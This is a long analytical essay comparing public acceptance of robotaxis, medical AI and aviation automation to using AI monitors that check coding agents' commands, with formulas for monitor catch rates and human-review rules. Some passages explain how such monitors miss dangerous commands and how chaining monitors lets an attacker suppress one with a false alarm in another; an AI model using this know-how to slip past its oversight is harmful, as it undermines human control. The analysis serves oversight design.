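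Asking what would satisfy opponents helps separate their motives. A perfectly safe robotaxi would put as many drivers out of work as a mediocre one, perhaps more, because more people would use it. In Washington State, a Teamsters representative argued for a human operator in every autonomous vehicle "regardless of the automation level", a demand that no safety record could meet. Vital City suggests making robotaxi companies buy or lease taxi permits from current holders. That would compensate some drivers without putting anyone in the car, so it could win over people worried about income but not people worried about crashes.

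Safety is still a legitimate concern. Rogelberg reports the unions' argument that the cars can't handle severe weather, and Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall. Boston and Minneapolis do, so the 82% figure doesn't show how the cars would handle a blizzard there. That is a good reason to test the cars for a winter with a person at the wheel, but not to require one permanently.

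Ordinary people also seem to have different reasons from the politicians. In a 2017 Pew poll cited by Shariff and colleagues, people who did not want to ride in a driverless car most often gave lack of trust (42%) and safety (30%) as their reasons. The poll is old, and refusing a ride is not the same as wanting a ban, but it suggests that public unease and organised opposition have different sources. The unease makes people more receptive to the unions' arguments, which helps the unions get legislation passed.

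Some people also object to cities' lack of control over robotaxis. Pickar's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) reported in July that none of the 12 US cities with robotaxis on their streets could regulate them, and that more than 16 states had overridden city law. Portland's councillors wanted to write their own rules before Oregon's legislature could do the same. In September, San Diego's council passed a resolution demanding local authority (The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A resident of either city could accept all of Waymo's published figures and still object to someone else making the decision.

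## What do medical algorithms show?

Patients, like passengers, often have to rely on a judgment they can't check themselves. Medicine, like driving, is only an analogy for AI-based oversight, but the medical studies test whether people resist algorithms because they worry that a machine will treat everyone alike and overlook what is different about their own case. That worry hardly arises with cars.

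### When the doctor and the machine are equally accurate

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) compared people's willingness to accept the same care from a human and from an AI, for needs ranging from stress to heart surgery. People were less likely to use the care if an AI provided it. When the two were equally accurate, participants would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than from the human to the AI.

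In another experiment, participants chose among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) scored how strongly each feature influenced the choices. The average scores were −29.8 for an AI provider, 26.5 for accuracy and −2.2 for price. The researchers conclude that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But the accuracy figures differed by six points at most, and a wider range would probably have put accuracy first.

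People disagreed far more about AI than about accuracy. The standard deviation of the AI score was 52.2, almost twice the size of its average. If individual scores followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have leaned towards the AI, and almost everyone would have wanted higher accuracy.

Three further experiments covered skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Some participants compared a human provider with an AI, and others compared two humans. The second provider's record was equal to the first's, somewhat better or much better. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. People preferred the human to the AI when both were equally accurate. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, note that the average rating favoured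 the AI whenever it had the better record.

| Service | AI somewhat better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Longoni and colleagues had written that people resisted medical AI even when it outperformed humans, and Pezzo and Beckstead objected that these ratings showed the opposite. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI, only that people favoured a better provider less strongly when it was an AI than when it was another human. The two sides therefore agree about the data but disagree about what counts as resistance. Accuracy accounted for 45% to 48% of the variation left after allowing for other factors, while whether the second provider was an AI accounted for 13% to 22%.

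Later studies with other designs have usually found the same preference, though it is often small. In a US survey experiment by Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. This is close to an even split, though the researchers call it substantial resistance. Some respondents read that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, which multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48. That would raise an undecided person's chance of choosing the AI from 50% to about 60%.

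Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people, covering consumer uses of AI well beyond medicine. The average aversion to AI was 0.21 standard deviations. This means a random person judging a human would give a better rating than a random person judging an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Zehnle and colleagues add that this resistance is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

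### What patients think a machine will miss

Longoni and colleagues attribute the preference to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI will take less account of a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances than a human would. If they are right, resistance should disappear when the AI adapts to the individual. It did in one of their experiments, where participants were as willing to use a personalised AI as a comparable human. The explanation also fits the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, in which people preferred AI only for tasks that seemed impersonal.

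In another of Longoni's experiments, human oversight of the AI's decisions also removed the reluctance. This result is harder to interpret, because people may want a doctor to adjust the decision to their case, catch the AI's errors or take responsibility.

Robertson and colleagues also found that when the AI clinic promised to listen to patients' values and goals, the odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 1.27. The clinic's staff would do the listening, in a 45-minute interview, so patients may accept a machine's diagnosis more readily if a person has listened to them first. A family doctor's recommendation of the clinic raised the odds by a factor of 1.25.

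*Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans*, a 2022 study of patients, supports the same explanation. It reports that people were reluctant to use medical AI even though they knew it could match experts' accuracy, partly because they doubted that it would tailor treatment to them. Privacy concerns also contributed. Concern for healthcare workers' wellbeing did not help explain the reluctance, which suggests that patients and taxi drivers have different reasons for resisting automation.

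Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, attribute resistance to medical algorithms partly to the algorithms seeming hard to understand, and partly to people's illusion that they understand how doctors decide. A similar illusion could lead people to favour human approval of an AI agent's actions. Someone who imagines a reviewer reading each command will trust human approval more than someone who has seen how quickly people click "approve".

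### How much a clinician's presence is worth

The Michigan study, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), gives the clearest estimate of what patients would give up to have a human in the room. It surveyed 3,000 US adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph it and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of such visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits cost the same but differed at random in six ways.

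| Feature of the visit | Alternative | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI equal to a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI equal to a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
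| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prominent hospital group | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. This is true across the whole range they tested, but much of the effect comes from avoiding an AI that is worse than an ordinary doctor. Improving an AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's adds 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence adds. If the effects simply add up, which the published analysis doesn't test, an average AI with a clinician present (37.5 points) would be slightly more attractive than an outstanding AI without one (32.5).

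The study also left unclear what respondents thought the clinician would do. Bracic and colleagues used the clinician's presence to represent a human in the loop, but respondents read only that a clinician would be there during the visit. They may have wanted someone to check the diagnosis, to answer questions or to keep them company. Every option also included AI, so the study couldn't measure how many people would have avoided it altogether.

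The results for approval are more encouraging for anyone who hopes to make automated systems acceptable without having a person oversee each one. If we again assume that effects add up, FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification together would be worth 22.2 points, more than the clinician. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment from January 2026, similarly reports that regulatory approval multiplied the odds of intending to use an AI device by 1.73, high performance by 1.59 and a clinician's oversight by 1.47. The margins of error overlap too much to rank the three, but the effect of approval was at least comparable to that of human oversight. Approval and oversight also made people less inclined to seek a second opinion.

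Saying nothing about an AI's weaknesses seems to have done little to make people choose it. Bracic's respondents were at least as likely to choose an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients as one whose training data they knew nothing about. They valued representative data, so they probably assumed that the unknown data was unrepresentative too.

The preference for a clinician is sometimes impractical. In *The algorithm will see you now*, Nicholson Price, a law professor and co-author of the study, warns in an interview with Wadley that clinicians won't always have the time or skill to oversee AI at each visit, and may not be available at all. A rule that a doctor must always be present would keep medical AI from places with few doctors, which have the most to gain from it.

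### AI beside the radiologist and AI alone

Respondents had to imagine an excellent medical AI, but a large trial has measured what AI adds to breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish experiment that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them detect cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group, compared with 73.8% in the standard group. In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm.

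The missed cancers are those that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Out of every 10,000 women, screening found cancer in about 64 with AI support and 50 without, but only about two fewer in the AI-supported group had a cancer diagnosed later. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have gone undiagnosed for those two years without AI support. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown too slowly to do harm, so the higher detection rate overstates the proven benefit.

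The trial compared radiologists with AI support to radiologists without it, and a radiologist read every scan in both groups, so it provides no estimate of how AI would do alone. But the AI decided which scans needed only one reader. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, this arrangement cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. A monitor that refers only doubtful commands to a person would save effort similarly, but nobody would look at the other commands.

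AI already reads some medical images without a specialist. Bracic and colleagues mention an FDA-cleared tool that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can damage sight, from images that a technician takes. An optometrist or ophthalmologist does not have to confirm the result. FDA clearance shows that a regulator accepts the tool, but it doesn't show whether patients do.

Studies of consultations come closest to measuring patients' acceptance of AI alone. *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* (2024) reports that people trusted a human doctor most, a doctor with AI less and AI alone least. They also expected to disclose less to the AI and to follow its treatment less faithfully. If patients really behaved that way, an AI that was more accurate in tests could still produce worse health. In the Quinnipiac poll on scans, by contrast, most people chose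 a combination of human and AI, but that poll stipulated that the AI was more accurate than a human, and a scan requires no conversation.

Resistance may rise abruptly when AI takes over the decision. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking*, a 2026 national experiment on family doctor services in China, varied how much of the work AI did. It found that people's willingness to seek care stayed fairly steady while AI had a small role and fell sharply once AI became the main decision-maker. Describing the AI as a specifically medical model made the drop smaller. This pattern would explain why patients can welcome AI in one study and refuse it in another, if AI was the main decision-maker only in the second.

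### Earning trust in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that allows AI to cross that point gradually. Nolla Health, a local company, received the state's permission to have AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages, based on the company's own account:

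1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. The AI then issues prescriptions directly, for up to 500 patients. A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, for eight weeks or more.
3. Finally, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human.

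To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The first stage has a human in the loop. After that, physicians can correct the system but usually can't stop a particular prescription in advance.

Tying autonomy to results is more demanding than waiting for people to get used to the machine, but meeting the targets wouldn't prove very much. With 95 agreements in 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. If 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about six in 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for acne, which the company chose because it is well understood and low-risk, but it would not be for heart drugs.

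Agreement with physicians is also an odd standard for an AI that might outperform them. The AI would fail if it correctly disagreed with physicians in 6% of cases, but would pass if it copied their mistakes. Physicians who see the AI's prescription first may also approve it out of habit, as users of coding agents do. The comparison would be more informative if physicians wrote their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's.

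An earlier Utah pilot suggests that state approval doesn't guarantee acceptance by medical professionals. That pilot lets an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the pilot halted. Board members know the clinical risks better than most people, though doctors also have a professional interest in who may prescribe. Patients in the acne pilot choose to download the app, so their willingness to use it will be no better evidence of the wider public's attitudes than Waymo's ridership is.

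### From prescriptions to an AI agent's commands

Some of these findings probably apply to AI that monitors other AI. People gave substantial weight to evidence of performance and to approval by an outside body, neither of which depends on a relationship with a doctor. Independent certification of an AI overseer might therefore reassure users who would otherwise insist on a human approver.

The wish to be listened to applies much less to AI-based oversight. A patient has symptoms to describe and may be frightened, but nobody needs a sympathetic listener when a monitor checks whether a command would erase a disk. Medical studies may therefore overstate resistance to AI-based oversight. The exception is a vague request, where a monitor could miss what the user intended. But the monitor can ask the user what they meant, which takes much less time than a 45-minute interview.

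Utah's stages would need changes to work for an AI monitor. Most patients who seek acne treatment have acne, so 100 cases provide plenty of relevant decisions. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 100 ordinary commands have about a 90% chance of containing none. A first stage would therefore have to include planted dangers, as Anthropic's test did. Reviewing a sample afterwards would be even less informative. If the monitor missed 11% of dangerous commands, a person who checked a random tenth of 10,000 commands would have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing a miss, and by then the missed commands might have deleted files.

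## What does aviation show?

Self-driving cars and medical algorithms take over a person's job. Aviation also has machines that monitor people doing the job, and rules on whether to follow the person or the machine when they conflict. This is closer to AI-based oversight, but still only an analogy, because these machines check pilots and air traffic controllers rather than AI systems, and they follow rules that engineers fixed in advance.

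### How the collision-avoidance system works

Controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart, and the airborne collision-avoidance system is a last resort for when they fail. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out how far away they are and how fast they are approaching, and estimates how soon they will be closest:

time left ≈ distance / closing speed

The threshold is a time rather than a distance, so a fast jet sets off an alert from further away than a slow one. The first alert, a traffic advisory, prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory directs them to climb, descend or otherwise change their vertical speed. When both aircraft carry the system, the units coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

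The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, describes how long it took to make the collision avoidance system credible to pilots. Prototypes in the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but in busy airspace they would have produced so many unnecessary alarms that crews would have stopped believing them. Engineers later tested an improved version on scheduled flights, with the display visible only to trained observers and not to the pilots. After a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people, the US Congress made the system compulsory on some aircraft.

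EUROCONTROL estimates that the current standard version cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to 4.9% of what it would be without the system, about a twentyfold reduction. The remaining risk includes collisions that the system itself could cause, the kind of harm that provokes betrayal aversion. The estimate comes from models rather than real traffic, and it covers only the system's logic, not equipment faults.

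### Two sets of instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

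| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend. |
| 36 | The system issues an advisory to descend in the Boeing and to climb in the Tupolev. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction. |
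| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear. |
| 8 | The Tupolev crew gets an advisory to climb faster and continues to descend. |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The BFU found that the advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. It also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if the system had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended beneath it.

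The Tupolev crew had reasons to follow the controller. He had spoken first and sounded urgent. Their operations manual called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions, although it also prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory. International guidance left the choice to the pilot. The crew had taken a course on the system but had never practised with it in a simulator. BFU suggests that the pilot in command may not have known that the other aircraft would normally get the opposite advisory.

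The controller was also covering two workstations on two radio frequencies because his colleague was resting, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their radar and tried eleven times to phone him.

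### How the machine came to outrank the controller

The same conflict had almost caused a larger disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes how a trainee controller's instruction contradicted the system's advisory, and two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by about 35 feet. At the time of the Überlingen collision, US rules already gave the system priority over the controller. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, did not settle which one pilots should follow.

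Japan's investigators published their report on that near-collision 11 days after Überlingen and asked ICAO to give the advisory priority, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The German investigators made the same recommendation in October 2002, and ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. The process worked, but it took nearly three years from the near-collision. If ICAO had changed the rules in the 17 months between the near-collision and Überlingen, the Tupolev crew would have had a clear instruction to climb.

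UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the current British rule, which follows the European text. Pilots must obey a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The only exception is when obeying would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". During that time the controller is also not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre, so the rule transfers responsibility along with authority until the danger is over.

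The case for putting the machine first is that it has better information. FlightGlobal explains that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than the cockpit system. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds, during which the two aircraft came about 2.4 nautical miles closer. BFU accepts that pilots should keep the final decision in principle, but says that in such a situation a pilot has "no better basis for his decision" than the system.

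### A rule that pilots often break

Pilots do not reliably follow the advisories, even though the rule is now clear. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports on radar data covering nine million flight hours. Pilots followed 38% of the advisories correctly. In 58% of cases, they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), reports that 34% flew in the opposite direction.

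Slow responses explain some of this, because the results were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but even then pilots flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Compliance was especially low for advisories to climb or descend, never exceeding 30%, according to FlightGlobal. It also notes EUROCONTROL's caution that the study could not directly determine whether these responses made flying less safe. The radar data also can't show why pilots responded as they did. They may have distrusted the system, misunderstood the advisory or been startled.

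Distrust is probably not the main reason, since the international pilots' federation joined the controllers in reminding members to obey the system's advisories. The modelled 20-fold reduction in risk is probably too optimistic for real flights, because EUROCONTROL calls pilots' responses the most important single factor in the system's performance. A newer version, which Europe approved in March 2025, partly compensates for pilots who don't follow advisories. In EUROCONTROL's tests, it gave about 47% more safety benefit than the old version when one of the two pilots ignored the advisory, and it issued about 60% fewer advisories overall.

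Even if pilots always obeyed the collision-avoidance system, collisions could still happen, because it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 two aircraft that both carried the system collided over Brazil, killing 154 people, because one crew did not know that their transponder had stopped working. Satellite-navigation jamming can also set off a false terrain warning, which automatically suppresses collision advisories. An attacker could therefore disable one automated check by triggering a false alarm in another, and anyone who combines several AI monitors would face the same risk.

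### A machine that takes the controls

The collision-avoidance system normally relies on a pilot to carry out its advice, but the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft itself. Its software compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map and continually calculates whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. When almost no margin remains, it rolls the jet upright, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot.

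Many fighter pilots were wary of the software at first. They fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unnecessary recovery could spoil an attack or put the jet in front of an enemy. The designers therefore gave the software three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing a crash comes last because pilots would switch off a system that endangered or annoyed them. For the same reason, the software acts later than a pilot who had noticed the danger normally would, so alert pilots seldom encounter it. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

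Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research, with flight tests on an F-16 fighter starting in 2009. According to Air Combat Command, those tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Test pilots set up the dives themselves, and the result is still consistent with a failure rate of almost two in 1,000, but the tests gave squadrons far more evidence than the manufacturer's assurances alone.

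The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The document is undated, so the total may now be higher. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. However, the 98% is the developer's own estimate, and the number of rescues does not show how often the system failed or intervened unnecessarily.

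One of those rescued was a foreign trainee in Arizona who lost consciousness during a hard turn. He would have died if the system had needed a human to approve the recovery manoeuvre. Edwards AFB reports that he later visited the test squadron that had proved the system. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked it. These were informal conversations, not a survey, but they suggest that the early doubts had faded among people who saw their colleagues survive.

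### The software that crashed two airliners

Boeing's 737 MAX is the strongest counterexample. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

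The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly brought it back up. He then handed control to his copilot, and the jet dived into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a sensor failed just after take-off on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew cut the electric power to the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not move the tail by hand at that speed. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

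The pilots of the Lion Air flight could not have known what was happening, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots who already flew the older 737 needed only a short computer course to move to the MAX. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it.

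The FAA's certification process missed the danger for several reasons. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only when a second kind of sensor also detected a sharp manoeuvre. It later dropped that condition and let the software move the tail about four times as far, but some FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know about the change. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within a few seconds. Investigators for a US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

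Within weeks of the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

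In the expected-loss formula, the loss from a false alarm, *A*, is small when a coding agent only has to retry a command. With MCAS, a false alarm could destroy the aircraft, so *A* was as large as the loss from a miss. A false alarm from Auto GCAS is less dangerous because an unnecessary recovery usually just sends the jet upwards. Likewise, an AI overseer that can only block commands is safer than one that can issue its own, even if both have the same catch rate.

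### Why pilots accepted some automation and not the rest

All three systems had a narrow task, so narrowness cannot distinguish MCAS from the others. A narrow task probably helped the other two, because engineers could test them against the clear standard of whether aircraft avoided each other or the ground. MCAS also had a clear purpose, but Boeing did not adequately test what would happen when its sensor was wrong.

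Training and disclosure distinguish the cases better. F-16 pilots knew that Auto GCAS existed and what it would do, and airline pilots learn to expect collision advisories. The Tupolev crew had incomplete training and contradictory manuals, and the MAX pilots were told nothing about MCAS. Independent investigators published what went wrong in each disaster, including failures by the authorities, and regulators could use their findings to correct the rule on collision advisories and the MCAS software. Three systems are too few to prove which condition matters most. The low compliance with collision advisories also shows that training remains imperfect even where the rule is settled.

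Published failures may matter as much as published successes. Anyone can read a second-by-second account of how the collision-avoidance system performed at Überlingen. Users of an AI overseer usually see its average catch rate and a few examples the developer chose.

### One pilot instead of two

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. They argue that existing automation makes this possible, and that it could eventually lead to flights with a single pilot from take-off to landing. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of both ideas. The study included EASA's tests in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024.

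In June 2025, EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two during cruise in current cockpits. It listed five concerns: detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as using the toilet. All five are about the remaining human, not whether the automation works.

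The Überlingen collision illustrates two of them. The Boeing's copilot had left for the toilet 12 seconds before the first alert, so the captain was alone when the advisory came. He began to descend within about two seconds, but the crew took 23 seconds to tell the controller, partly because he had no help and partly because the frequency was busy. The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit. One of them twice pointed out the correct advisory, but the pilot in command did not act on it.

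Pilots' unions had campaigned against the proposals. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, argues that reduced crews would remove highly qualified safety professionals from the flight deck, and that aviation becomes less safe when economic gain comes first. Its members also have an interest in protecting their jobs. But pilots' organisations support giving a machine priority over an air traffic controller, so they don't oppose automated authority in general. They object to automation that replaces a pilot, which is where the risks to safety and employment both arise.

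AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reports that EASA's pause followed strong union opposition. EASA cites a lack of evidence. Both accounts can be true, but EASA's finding gives the unions less support than the pause might suggest, because failing to demonstrate equal safety is different from showing that one pilot is more dangerous. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before proceeding. EASA's rulemaking now concentrates on a "Smart Cockpit" that would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload. The technology must first be shown to work with two pilots on board, much as early collision-avoidance displays ran where only observers could see them. Airbus is expected to continue its own research.

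### What passengers know

The investment bank UBS surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, Europe and Australia about flights without any pilot. It commissioned the survey in June 2017, according to RTTNews' *People Skeptical About Pilotless Planes* (2017). About 54% said they were unlikely to take such a flight, and 17% said they were likely to. Fox Business' *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study* reports that willingness was highest in the United States, at 27%, and lowest in France and Germany.

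A lower fare made little difference. Half of the respondents said they would not buy a ticket for a pilotless flight even if it was cheaper. UBS expected savings of only about a tenth of the fare, according to Swissinfo. Many people would not accept even a slight risk of dying for that. UBS also argued that pilotless aircraft would be safer, since it attributed 70% to 80% of accidents to human error. That figure can't establish the claim because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. The survey is more than nine years old and predates the MAX crashes. It covered flights with no pilot, so it does not show how passengers would feel about flights with a single pilot.

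Most of the people who gave those answers also did not know how much automation they already relied on. Many modern airliners can land themselves, stay on the centre of the runway and brake, and most passengers do not realise it (Fortune, 2017). Some of the 54% had probably already flown on an aircraft that landed itself while two pilots monitored it. Few passengers are likely to know that a collision advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions, since nobody asked for their consent and the rule requires nothing of them.

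Pilots, controllers and regulators knowingly accepted automated systems that can overrule people, after years of tests and argument. Most passengers never noticed these systems, so their willingness to fly shows confidence in airlines and crews more than acceptance of the automation. Most of them, for example, heard of MCAS only after the crashes it caused had killed 346 people.

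## Does adding a human make an automated check safer?

Aviation regulators had to decide whether pilots should follow a collision advisory or an air traffic controller when the two conflict. Anyone who adds a human reviewer to an AI overseer must likewise decide which one prevails when they disagree, and that decision largely determines whether the reviewer makes the system safer.

### Who can overrule whom

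Suppose an automated monitor catches 90% of dangerous commands and a person reading the same commands catches 15%, slightly more than Anthropic's testers did. If either can block a command, a dangerous one gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are unrelated, that happens 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5% of the time, so the catch rate rises to 91.5%. The real gain is usually smaller because people and machines tend to miss the same things. In the Claude Code test, the gain would have been 0.6 percentage points.

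Suppose the monitor's alarms take effect only when a person confirms them. People do better here than when reading commands without an alarm, because they know where to look. But if they uphold 80% of the correct alarms, the catch rate is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, well below the 90% the monitor would catch alone.

Adding a person also changes the false alarm rate. The table assumes that the monitor wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless commands, that the person wrongly stops 1% of the harmless commands the monitor would allow, and that the person upholds one in five of the monitor's false alarms.

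| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90% | 0.4% |
| Either may block | 91.5% | 1.4% |
| Person must confirm each alarm | 72% | 0.08% |
| Person sees the monitor's verdict and decides every case | 73.5% | 1.1% |

The best rule depends on which error does more harm. Among a million commands, 1,000 of them dangerous, letting the person block commands as well would stop 15 more dangerous ones, but someone would have to read about 995,000 commands that the monitor had allowed, and would wrongly stop almost 10,000 of them. Requiring the person to confirm the monitor's blocks would let through 180 more dangerous commands and spare about 3,200 harmless ones. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, that is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 18 false alarms. Requiring confirmation would therefore be a bad rule for a monitor that prevents database deletions,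 but it could be a good one for a system like MCAS, where acting on a false alarm can destroy the aircraft.

When the person decides every case, the combined catch rate is

*C* = *cu* + (1 − *c*)*h*

where *c* is the monitor's catch rate, *u* is the share of its correct alarms that the person upholds, and *h* is the share of its misses that the person catches. The person improves on the monitor only if the catches they add, (1 − *c*)*h*, outnumber the ones they throw away, *c*(1 − *u*). With a monitor that catches 90% and a person who catches 15% of its misses, the person would have to uphold more than 98.3% of the correct alarms. If the monitor caught only half of the dangerous commands, upholding 85% would be enough. The better the machine, the less often a person can afford to overrule it wrongly.

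### What happens in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations. In every row but the first, the comparison is with whichever of the two did better alone.

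| Comparison | Average effect of combining |
|---|---|
| Against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Human better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than human alone | −0.54 |

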